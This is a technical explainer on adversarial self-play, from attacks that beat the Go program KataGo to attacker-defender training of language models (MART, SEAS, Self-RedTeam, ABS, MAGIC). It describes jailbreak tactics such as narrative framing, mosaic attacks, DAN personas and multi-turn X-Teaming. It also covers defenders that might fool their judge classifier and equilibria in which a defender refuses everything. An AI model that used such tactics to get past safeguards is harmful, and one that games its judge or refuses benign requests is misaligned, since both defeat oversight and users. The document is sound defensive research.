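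If the mixture is always the Nash equilibrium of the current table and the first policy is rock, the method adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium of the three-policy table gives each policy a probability of one third. No new policy can gain anything against that mixture, so the process stops. In larger games, the set grows for much longer and filling in the table takes much more computation. Going from 10 policies on each side to 100 raises the number of pairings to simulate from 100 to 10,000.

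AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league with different kinds of opponents. Zong and colleagues describe its main agents as training with exploiters, which target weaknesses that ordinary play has not revealed, and with past versions, which prevent forgetting by keeping old strategies in the training data. A defender that trained only on new attacks might forget the old ones. GPT-Red's group of defenders applies part of this idea to language models.

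### How self-play reached superhuman strength in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game with a single neural network that plays both sides. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

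Before choosing a move, the program searches through possible continuations, using the network's move probabilities to decide which to explore and its win estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. The search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities more closely match the search results and its win estimates more closely match the game outcomes. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. The opponent improves at the same rate because it is the same network.

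KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, uses this method with several improvements. By 2022, its training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one Nvidia V100, a chip common in AI research. Search is measured in visits per move. Without search, KataGo was about as strong as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

There were reasons to expect such a program to be hard to exploit. Self-play should expose any weakness that is easy to find, and idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. Some researchers had also argued that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, become rarer in games such as Go as the players get stronger.

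### The attacker that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training they could query KataGo's network on any position. They used KataGo's training method with two main changes. Their search predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of their own, and they learned only from their own moves, because the goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

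An untrained attacker would lose almost every game to a program this strong. Wang and colleagues therefore started by training the attacker against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, and moved to a stronger version each time the attacker won often enough. They then increased the amount of search KataGo used in steps. This is also a curriculum, but the researchers designed it, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats.

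Their first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

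The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows one of the games. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a loop of connected stones, then gradually surrounds it over more than 100 moves. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging whether such a group is safe, and that the shape is normally very rare. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

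This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Human amateurs beat the same attacker. It had learned to steer the game towards one mistake that KataGo makes, and needed little other skill at Go to beat it. An opponent who sees the danger to the circular group can save it, and the attacker is otherwise a weak player. So KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Some researchers had expected this rock-paper-scissors pattern to have mostly disappeared at KataGo's level of play.

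People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server, according to *Human games*, another page of the project's website. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would win almost every game. The attack is therefore a general strategy and does not depend on a memorised sequence of moves.

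The results separate two properties that are easy to confuse. Let W(d, a) be the probability that defender d beats attacker a:

- strength in training = the average of W(d, a) over the opponents that d meets in training
- robustness = the minimum of W(d, a) over all possible opponents

Self-play raises an agent's average win rate across opponents, but it raises the minimum, the win rate against the worst possible opponent, only if the training opponents come close to that one. Nobody can calculate this minimum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but a trained attacker gives an upper limit on it. For KataGo at 4,096 visits, that limit was below 3%, even though KataGo would be a heavy favourite against any human playing normally.

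### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against networks with this defence, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing circular groups.

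Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: later KataGo networks with more of this training, nine alternating rounds of attacker and defender training, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

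| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's or the new program's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 91% | 512 |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine alternating rounds | Cyclic, by the final attacker of the rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
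| Nine alternating rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine alternating rounds | Cyclic, by the same separate attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

In the two-stone gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. This was a new kind of attack, while the others in the table are all variants of the cyclic attack, which the developers had been training KataGo to resist.

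Of these defences, the nine rounds of training are the closest to adversarial co-training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. Tseng and colleagues later matched attackers and defenders from different rounds. With at least 16 visits, the defenders usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and the attackers also did well against earlier defenders.

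So this training did not cycle through the same attacks and defenses. Tseng and colleagues attribute the defenders' memory of old attacks to the size of their training data, which still included games from every earlier round. Attackers still succeeded by changing the size and position of the circular group, or the stones inside it. A human can defend against all these variations in much the same way, but the defender had not learned a rule that covered them.

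The nine rounds did make the defender harder to attack, at least for a separately trained attacker. That attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's compute to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic attack had quickly extended to higher levels of search. But the final attacker from the nine rounds, using 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so a test with only the separate attacker would have made the defender look safe at high levels of search.

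Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks caused the weakness, since the other programs that had it probably shared that design. The new program learned only from self-play and reached roughly the level of the best humans. It had the same weakness, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They reached this explanation mainly by elimination, and they do not rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

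Players still seem to consider the weakness unfixed. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes former world champion Ke Jie as saying on a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing in a deliberately weak and chaotic way, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. This fits Pelrine's results, but a livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a series of recorded games.

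A more famous human victory that summer, by the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, did not rely on KataGo misjudging a circular group. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reported in Korean that Shin lost the first of three games and won the next two by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory. He had a two-stone head start and extra time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), so the match measured how far a strong human can get with a handicap.

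Self-play agents have other weaknesses in much smaller games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents in poker variants and other games against an adversary that removes some of their legal moves. As the poker variants grew from 50 to 5,531 states, the adversary's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 to 4.8 times. Further training did not help the agents recover. This threat differs from the one in Go because an ordinary opponent cannot remove legal moves, but in both cases the agents faced something they had not met in training.

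Go should be one of the easier games in which to build a robust defender. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves, the rules determine the winner, and playing well against attackers does not require playing worse against other opponents. A language-model defender faces a much larger range of inputs and also has to avoid refusing harmless requests.

Both research teams suggest training against populations of opponents as a possible remedy, using methods such as policy-space response oracles, but neither tested this on the cyclic attack. A population helps only if it contains attacks from which the defender can learn something general, and in Go those attacks took a lot of compute to find. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

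## Self-RedTeam: one language model playing both sides

Several teams trained attacker and defender language models in alternating rounds, much like the nine rounds in Go, before anyone trained them against each other continuously. Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaced the rounds with continuous training. It also uses the same network as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role.

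### Alternating rounds in MART and SEAS

In *MART*, researchers from Meta and the University of Illinois started the attacker and the defender from the same 65-billion-parameter model, which could follow instructions but had little safety training. The attacker's first examples came from about 1,700 handwritten prompts, and its task was to take a prompt and write a similar one. The defender answered each new prompt. One reward model scored the answer for safety, and another scored it for helpfulness.

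These scores determined the next round's training data. A low safety score meant the attack had succeeded, so the attacker trained with the old prompt as input and the new one as output. The defender trained on answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness. The attacker then built new prompts from its latest successful ones to attack the updated defender.

Over four rounds, the share of unsafe answers to a separate set of handwritten attacks fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, as judged by the same safety reward model that had selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The attacker's success rate also fell, from about 30% in each of the first two rounds to 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth, which left too few successful prompts to train on. The researchers suggested adding attacks from outside.

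*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also trained in rounds, but used DPO's loss for both sides. The attacker trained on pairs of prompts, with one that worked preferred over one that failed. The defender trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the safe response preferred over the unsafe one. After one round, the defender's attack success rate on the paper's own test prompts was 21.4%, compared with 67.9% for a defender that had only imitated the safe responses. After three rounds it was 7.0%, down from 62.2% at the start. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, was the judge throughout.

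The cross-play results are less reassuring. Diao and colleagues tested every attacker against every defender, and the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | Starting defender | Defender after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
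| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Every attacker does worse against the final defender than against the starting one, so the defender keeps much of what it learns. But the final attacker beats the final defender 74% of the time, more often than the starting attacker beat the starting defender. The final defender had trained on prompts from the previous attacker, not the final one. A defender can therefore have a low attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed test set and a very high one against an attacker that has just adapted.

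Training the defender in three rounds worked better than training it once. When Diao and colleagues gave the starting defender the data from all three rounds in a single update, its ASR on the test prompts was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% after training in rounds.

Self-RedTeam removes the delay between rounds. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of Self-RedTeam's senior authors, explains that companies work in rounds because a red team can attack a finished model and hand over a dataset of attacks without changing how anyone else works. Jaques thinks the drawback is that the red team keeps finding the same few exploits. If the defender learns to resist an attack as soon as the attacker finds it, the attacker has a reason to look for another.

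### One game, from seed to reward

Each game starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and benign requests that resemble them. For example, a harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a benign one might ask for a program that reads public government files. The model receives the seed with instructions to act as the attacker. It reasons privately about how to revise the request, then writes the new prompt.

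The same model then plays the defender. It sees the rewritten prompt but not the seed or the attacker's reasoning, and it also reasons privately before responding. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It sees the rewritten prompt and the response, but not the reasoning of either side.

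These labels determine both models' rewards. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed. The table sets both amounts to 1 for illustration.

| Rewritten prompt | Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
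|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Half the seed prompts are benign, so a defender can't get the maximum reward by refusing everything. In the illustration, a defender that always refuses averages a reward of 1 per game, while one that perfectly distinguishes harmful from benign prompts averages 2. The attacker rewrites only half of the harmful seeds and half of the benign ones. The defender receives the rest unchanged, so it also trains on ordinary requests.

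Two other rewards don't depend on who wins. Both sides are rewarded for separating their reasoning from their answer in the required format. The attacker is also rewarded if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or benign, and penalized if the label changes. Without this faithfulness reward, the attacker could turn benign seeds into harmful requests, leaving the defender without suspicious-looking prompts that it should answer. However, the check compares only the labels, so an attacker that replaces one harmful request with a completely different one still passes.

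The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, samples one output per prompt and compares its reward with others in the batch, whereas GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. Because the batch contains two roles, it matters which outputs are compared. Suppose the defender wins 99 games out of 100, earning +2 for each win and −2 for the loss, and the attacker gets the opposite rewards. If the algorithm pools both roles, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so each of the attacker's 99 failures gets an advantage of −1 and its one success gets +1. The attacker's update would then mostly make its failed attempts less likely.

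Self-RedTeam normalises rewards separately for the attacker and the defender. The attacker's mean reward is then −1.96, each failed attack gets an advantage of about −0.1, and the successful one gets about +9.9. Both roles therefore learn mainly from the game in which the attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation particularly important for good performance.

### The equilibrium theorem

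Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The proof uses a simpler reward than the one used in training. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe response scores between 0 and 1, with 0 for a bare refusal, which is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to maximise the average score and the attacker tries to minimise it. Let V(a, d) be the average score when attacker a plays defender d, and let a* and d* be the equilibrium strategies.

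1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker, so V(a*, always refuse) = 0.
2. At equilibrium, the defender cannot gain by switching to that strategy, so V(a*, d*) ≥ 0.
3. The attacker cannot gain by switching either, even to sending a single prompt x in every game. So V(x, d*) ≥ V(a*, d*) ≥ 0 for every prompt x.

So no prompt can push the defender's expected score below 0. If the defender always gives the same response to a prompt, that response must be safe, because an unsafe one would score −1.

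A language model usually samples its responses, though, and responses that average 0 can include some unsafe ones. Suppose the defender responds to x unsafely with probability p, and its other responses average s. The theorem then requires (1 − p)s − p ≥ 0, which means p ≤ s / (1 + s). If the other responses are all refusals, s is 0 and p must be 0, but if they are all excellent safe answers, s is 1 and p can be as high as 1/2. At equilibrium, the defender can respond unsafely only to prompts that the attacker never sends. On prompts the attacker does send, the defender could raise its score by replacing any unsafe response with a refusal, so it gives no unsafe responses.

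"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful response that it misclassifies as safe counts as a success for the defender. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which the paper's appendix says is not guaranteed. Jaques describes the game as "at least pointing us in the right direction". The results suggest that training stops well short of an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender would withstand every test prompt that the training judge scores, but the largest model still fails on 37% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak after training with the full method.

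The rewards for format and faithfulness are not part of the theorem's zero-sum game. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues treat them as soft versions of rules about which strategies each side may use. Under these rules, an attacker must remain able to write benign prompts, and a defender must not refuse benign queries. They argue that sufficiently large penalties bring the result close to an equilibrium of the restricted game, and that the theorem applies to that game unchanged.

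This proof has a gap because its first step needs a defender that refuses everything, which the rule against refusing benign queries excludes. A defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every benign one could replace it, but the guarantee would then depend on some available defender already being able to tell the two apart, which is much of what training has to teach. The third step has a similar problem, because an attacker that must remain able to write benign prompts may not be free to send the same harmful prompt in every game. The theorem is a reason to try self-play, but it provides little evidence of how safe a particular trained model is.

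### How much the learning attacker added

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of that Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed. Each run used 26,000 seeds and took about two to four hours on four high-end GPUs.

The ablations compare self-play with "defender-only" training, which trains the defender by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Some runs add supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 benign prompts, with answers and reasoning that the starting model generated. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two columns use WildJailbreak's disguised requests, which are separate from its plain seeds. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

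| Training | ASR on disguised harmful requests | Disguised benign requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.91% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.51% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 20.99% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.73% |
| Defender-only with fine-tuning | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.50% |
| Self-play with fine-tuning (the full method) | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.09% |

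Self-play cut the attack success rate to about half that of defender-only training, but the model became much worse at following ordinary instructions. The cause is probably the reasoning format, which the starting model had not been trained to use, rather than the learning attacker. Defender-only training did almost as much damage, and self-play without hidden reasoning did none. Fine-tuning restored the AlpacaEval score but lost some of the safety gain, and it reduced self-play's lead over defender-only training from 24 percentage points to 13.

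For this model, leaving out the hidden reasoning looks like a good alternative to the full method. It gives a lower ASR and almost the same AlpacaEval score, although the model refuses slightly more benign requests. The same change fails on the standard Llama model, which answered only 52.8% of the disguised benign requests without hidden reasoning, compared with 93.6% under the full method.

It is less clear how much of self-play's lead comes from the attacker's continued learning. Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only baseline as training on static attacks, but their account of the data suggests that these were the plain seed prompts, because only runs with an active attacker rewrote any of them. A defender trained on rewrites from a frozen attacker might have done better on disguised requests than this baseline did, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

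The lead also depends on the test. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt an unrestricted persona. The next table compares the ASR on WildJailbreak and DAN when both training methods include fine-tuning.

| Model | WildJailbreak, defender-only | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, defender-only | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
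| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Self-play gives better results on WildJailbreak for every model, but on DAN it helps only the model that started without refusals. The seeds also come from WildJailbreak, so its test prompts are probably closer to what the defender saw in training. Without the fine-tuning, self-play led on DAN for all three Qwen models, with an ASR of 4.0% against 12.2% for the largest. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reduce this broader robustness while improving conversation.

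The AdvGame team got similar results, reprinted by Bullwinkel and colleagues, when it tested a Self-RedTeam version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ASR fell from 85.9% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak, but only from 39.3% to 36.6% on DAN and from 18.8% to 16.8% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The share of harmless requests the model answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 95.6% to 82.8%.

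Liu and colleagues report much better figures for the same base model, with DAN falling from 39.0% to 22.2% and XSTest compliance rising from 94.8% to 96.0%. The other team's results predate the final version of the paper, so the teams may have tested different versions of the method. Until someone explains the difference in results, the improvement on WildJailbreak is the best-supported result.

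The ICML abstract reports a safety improvement of up to 95%. That is close to Llama's result on plain harmful requests in one benchmark, where the share of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Across all the tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, the four ordinary models improved by an average of between 33% and 45%.

### Attacks over several turns, and other defences

The benchmarks above use prompts written in advance. Liu and colleagues also tested three methods that search for attacks on a particular model. Two of these are PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompt after each response, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts through selection and mutation. Against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play training cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%.

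X-Teaming was much harder to stop. In this attack, GPT-4o plans a series of innocent-looking questions that lead towards a harmful goal, and another model carries out the plan. The test covered 50 harmful behaviours, with ten plans for each and three turns per conversation. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 62% for the smallest Qwen model, from 88% to 80% for the middle one and from 76% to 66% for the largest.

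One likely reason is that a Self-RedTeam game has only one prompt and one response. The attacker can't build on an earlier answer, so the defender never has to notice where a conversation is heading. The smallest model improved most and ended with the lowest rate, which is odd because the largest did best against PAIR and AutoDAN. With only 50 behaviours, some of that may be chance.

Self-RedTeam's main advantage over two defences that intervene in a model's internal activations is consistency. On Llama, latent adversarial training (LLM-LAT) lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak to 13.8%, compared with 19.2% for Self-RedTeam. But the LLM-LAT model answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, while the Self-RedTeam model answered 94.8%. CircuitBreaker, the other defence, did better than Self-RedTeam on DAN and AlpacaEval for Llama and worse on WildJailbreak, but it had almost no effect on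 Qwen. Self-RedTeam worked on both model families without any change to its main settings.

Self-play took 47% longer than defender-only training on Llama and 44% longer on the middle Qwen model, mostly because the attacker's prompts increased the number of training samples by half. When fine-tuning time is included, the difference disappeared on Llama and was about 15% on Qwen. Self-play needed no additional GPU memory because both roles share one set of parameters.

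### Whether a learning defender keeps attacks varied

Once an attacker finds the tactic that works best against a frozen defender, it can repeat that tactic indefinitely instead of trying others. To see whether a learning defender prevents this attack collapse, Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from the end of each kind of training and had GPT-4o assign each to one of 35 known tactics.

When the attacker trained alone, 86.3% of its attacks placed the request in a detailed narrative. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of attacks, and three were about equally common: using a detailed narrative, making the wording milder, and implying the harm without stating it.

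The variety in such a distribution can be summarised as 2^H, where H is its entropy in bits. This is the number of equally common tactics that would be just as varied. It was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 for the attacker that trained alone. The attacker that trained alone also often turned seed requests on different subjects into variations on a disinformation campaign. Its rewritten prompts kept the seed's harmful or benign label only about 60% of the time.

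Self-play seems mainly to preserve the variety the model already had. The self-play attacker scored only about 4% higher than the same model before training on a measure of how much the attacks differ in meaning. The original model also assigned much lower probabilities to the self-play attacker's attacks than to its own. Liu and colleagues argue that this shows self-play found new attacks, but it is weak evidence of new tactics because a model usually assigns higher probabilities to its own writing than to another model's.

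Training the defender alongside the attacker is not enough to keep attacks varied. Self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks of any setup, including the one that trained the attacker alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who alternated between training separate attacker and defender models, also found that their attacker settled into a few ways of framing a request. Two techniques for keeping its word choices more random did not solve the problem, since an attacker can vary its wording while repeating the same tactic. The researchers suggest rewarding new tactics directly.

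### Did the defender only learn to please its judge?

WildGuard provides the reward in training and also scores several of the tests, including WildJailbreak. A defender could therefore appear safer by learning to write harmful responses that WildGuard does not flag. Liu and colleagues offer three replies to this concern.

They first changed the training judge, using Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier from a different developer, to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and WildGuard to test it. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes, training with another judge should have made the WildGuard scores worse. Instead, the ASR on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, slightly better than the 48.9% from training with WildGuard, and 8 of the 11 measures improved. This is good evidence against an exploit specific to WildGuard, though the model could still have exploited mistakes that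 both classifiers make.

Their second reply is that the trained models were harder to attack with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which use other judges. The HarmBench classifier scored the first two and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming. This evidence is strongest for PAIR, whose success fell by between 39% and 51%. It is weaker for X-Teaming against the middle Qwen model, where success fell by only 9%.

In the third reply, Liu and colleagues say that Self-RedTeam improves on four benchmarks with predefined labels, including DAN and XSTest. However, Llama's refusal rate on one of the four, StrongREJECT, fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.8%. The labels also establish only which prompts should be refused, so a classifier still has to decide whether the model refused.

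None of the three replies uses human raters. Comparing a judge's ratings with people's can help show whether a defender has learned to exploit the judge, but the results can be hard to interpret. Before training, *MART*'s safety reward model flagged more of the answers on its main test than people did (31.4% against 17.2%). Afterwards it flagged fewer (4.8% against 8.0%), as one would expect if the defender had learned to exploit it. However, the reward model also flagged only about half as many answers as people did for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, none of which had trained against it, so it may simply have been too lenient with the style of well-trained assistants.

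The evidence makes it unlikely that Self-RedTeam's improvement comes only from exploiting the judge. The size of the improvement is less certain because it varies so much with the test and the judge.

### When the attacker refuses to attack

Liu and colleagues used one model in both roles because this takes less memory than using two, and because it let them study how far a model can improve by finding its own weaknesses, without adapting to the patterns of an outside attacker.

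Sharing parameters caused a problem with Llama, whose safety training carried over into the attacker's role. The attacker declined to rewrite the seed in 25.3% of 4,527 sampled attempts, compared with 7.2% for the Llama version without refusals and about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's general tendency to over-refuse. They also point out that Llama's defender still improved, which was the purpose of the training.

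The attacker and defender share parameters, so updates that make the defender more willing to refuse can also make the attacker more willing to refuse. If the attacker declines to attack, the defender learns little about resisting attacks. The obvious remedy is to give each role its own parameters.

A less visible problem would be a weakness that neither role can find. In Go, Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's blind spot survived self-play because its opponent had the same one. A language model explicitly told to attack may be better at finding its own weaknesses than a Go program that only tries to win. But in Self-RedTeam's ablations, the two roles share parameters whenever both are learning, so the experiments cannot show what a separate attacker would have found.

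## Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play and MAGIC: giving each side its own parameters

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object to both the theory and the design of Self-RedTeam. They show that a defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium, just as a safe and helpful one can. They also argue that when both roles share parameters, training the defender weakens the attacker it is supposed to learn from. Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and gives each role its own small set of parameters.

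### Two very different defenders at equilibrium

Suppose the attacker in the zero-sum game of Self-RedTeam's theorem can send only two prompts, a request for a confidential PIN and a request for an email summary. The defender's payoff, shown in the table, is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal and 1 for a safe, helpful answer.

| | Defender refuses everything | Defender refuses only the PIN request | Defender answers everything |
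|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker asks for the PIN | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Attacker asks for the summary | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker that always asks for the PIN and a defender that refuses everything are in a Nash equilibrium. The defender can't gain by switching, because no response to the PIN request earns more than 0. The attacker can't gain either, because a refusal earns 0 whatever the prompt.

A defender that refuses only the PIN request is also in equilibrium with this attacker. It gets the same 0, which is the most it can get against this attacker, and the attacker would only help the defender by asking for the summary instead.

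La Malfa and colleagues prove the general version. They call a prompt malicious if no response to it earns more than 0, and they define an oracle as a defender that gives the best possible response to every prompt. Against an oracle, the attacker does best by sending only malicious prompts, and on those the oracle earns no more than a defender that always refuses. Their proof for the refusing defender keeps the attacker close to a strategy that sends only malicious prompts, but one malicious prompt is enough for the result, since every attack does equally well against a defender that always refuses.

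They present the two defenders as the lower and upper extremes of the defender's payoff. But every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same payoff, which here is 0. The two defenders differ only on prompts the attacker never sends. An attacker free to choose its prompts has no reason to send harmless ones, so its attacks cannot teach the defender to answer them.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to mosaic attacks, which split a harmful goal into several requests that each look harmless alone. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques worked on both this paper and Self-RedTeam. In the paper's game, the defender's reward for a malicious conversation is −1 if it ends in harm and 0 otherwise.

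Their Proposition 6.1 assumes that a conversation containing only refusals never ends in harm, so a defender that refuses every request always scores exactly 0. No defender can score higher, because this game gives no credit for being helpful. Constant refusal is therefore in equilibrium with every possible attacker.

Mosaic attacks also make it harder to avoid refusing harmless requests. The same request might complete a harmful plan in one conversation and be ordinary in another. A defender that receives only the latest message cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must refuse both to prevent all harm. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that remembering a fixed number of recent messages is not enough in general either, because the revealing request may lie further back. The paper proposes a different objective, which is to find, among defenders that never allow harm, the one with the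 highest worst-case helpfulness in benign conversations.

### How far benign seeds and refusal penalties help

Self-RedTeam's training differs from the game in its theorem. Benign seeds and a faithfulness reward ensure that the defender keeps getting harmless prompts, and it loses reward for refusing them, so constant refusal is no longer a best response. The Self-RedTeam models that La Malfa and colleagues tested still answered between 88.8% and 96.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Their objection therefore shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender is useful, but not that training leads to constant refusal.

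*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also changes the definition of equilibrium. It uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing to summarise the email is not a best response, so constant refusal is not an equilibrium of the small game above under this definition.

The stricter definition also strengthens the safety guarantee. If every prompt has at least one response with a reward of 0 or more, the defender's best response to any prompt never has a negative reward. The defender then gives no unsafe responses, whereas Self-RedTeam's theorem allows some on prompts that the attacker never sends. However, the defender cannot learn the right response to a prompt that never appears in training. Wen and colleagues therefore also use equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds and penalise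 the defender for refusing the benign ones.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward for responding to attacks. An unsafe response earns −1, a bare refusal earns 0, and a safe response that offers useful guidance earns 1. If every harmful request has a safe response with useful guidance, refusal is never the best response, so the equilibrium with constant refusal disappears even without benign seeds.

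These changes remove the incentive to refuse every request, but a defender can still refuse too much. The training runs in *Reflections and Fragments* used 900 benign seeds alongside 815 malicious ones and rewarded the defender for helpful answers to the benign ones. Even so, the refusal rate for benign requests on WildJailbreak rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for a Qwen3.6 model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for a Gemma 4 model.

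### What happens when both roles update the same parameters

The argument against shared parameters starts from the training update. Let y_A be the attacker's prompt, y_D the defender's response and r the defender's reward. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined gradient as

E[r·(∇log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇log π(y_A))]

Here, moving the parameters along ∇log π of a text makes that text more probable. If the defender withstands the attack, r is positive, and the update makes the response more probable and the prompt less probable. If the attack succeeds, r is negative and both changes reverse.

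La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes interfere with each other because they act on the same parameters. The model then settles into what they call self-consistency. The attacker avoids prompts that the defender already handles but does not discover stronger ones, so the defender has little pressure to improve.

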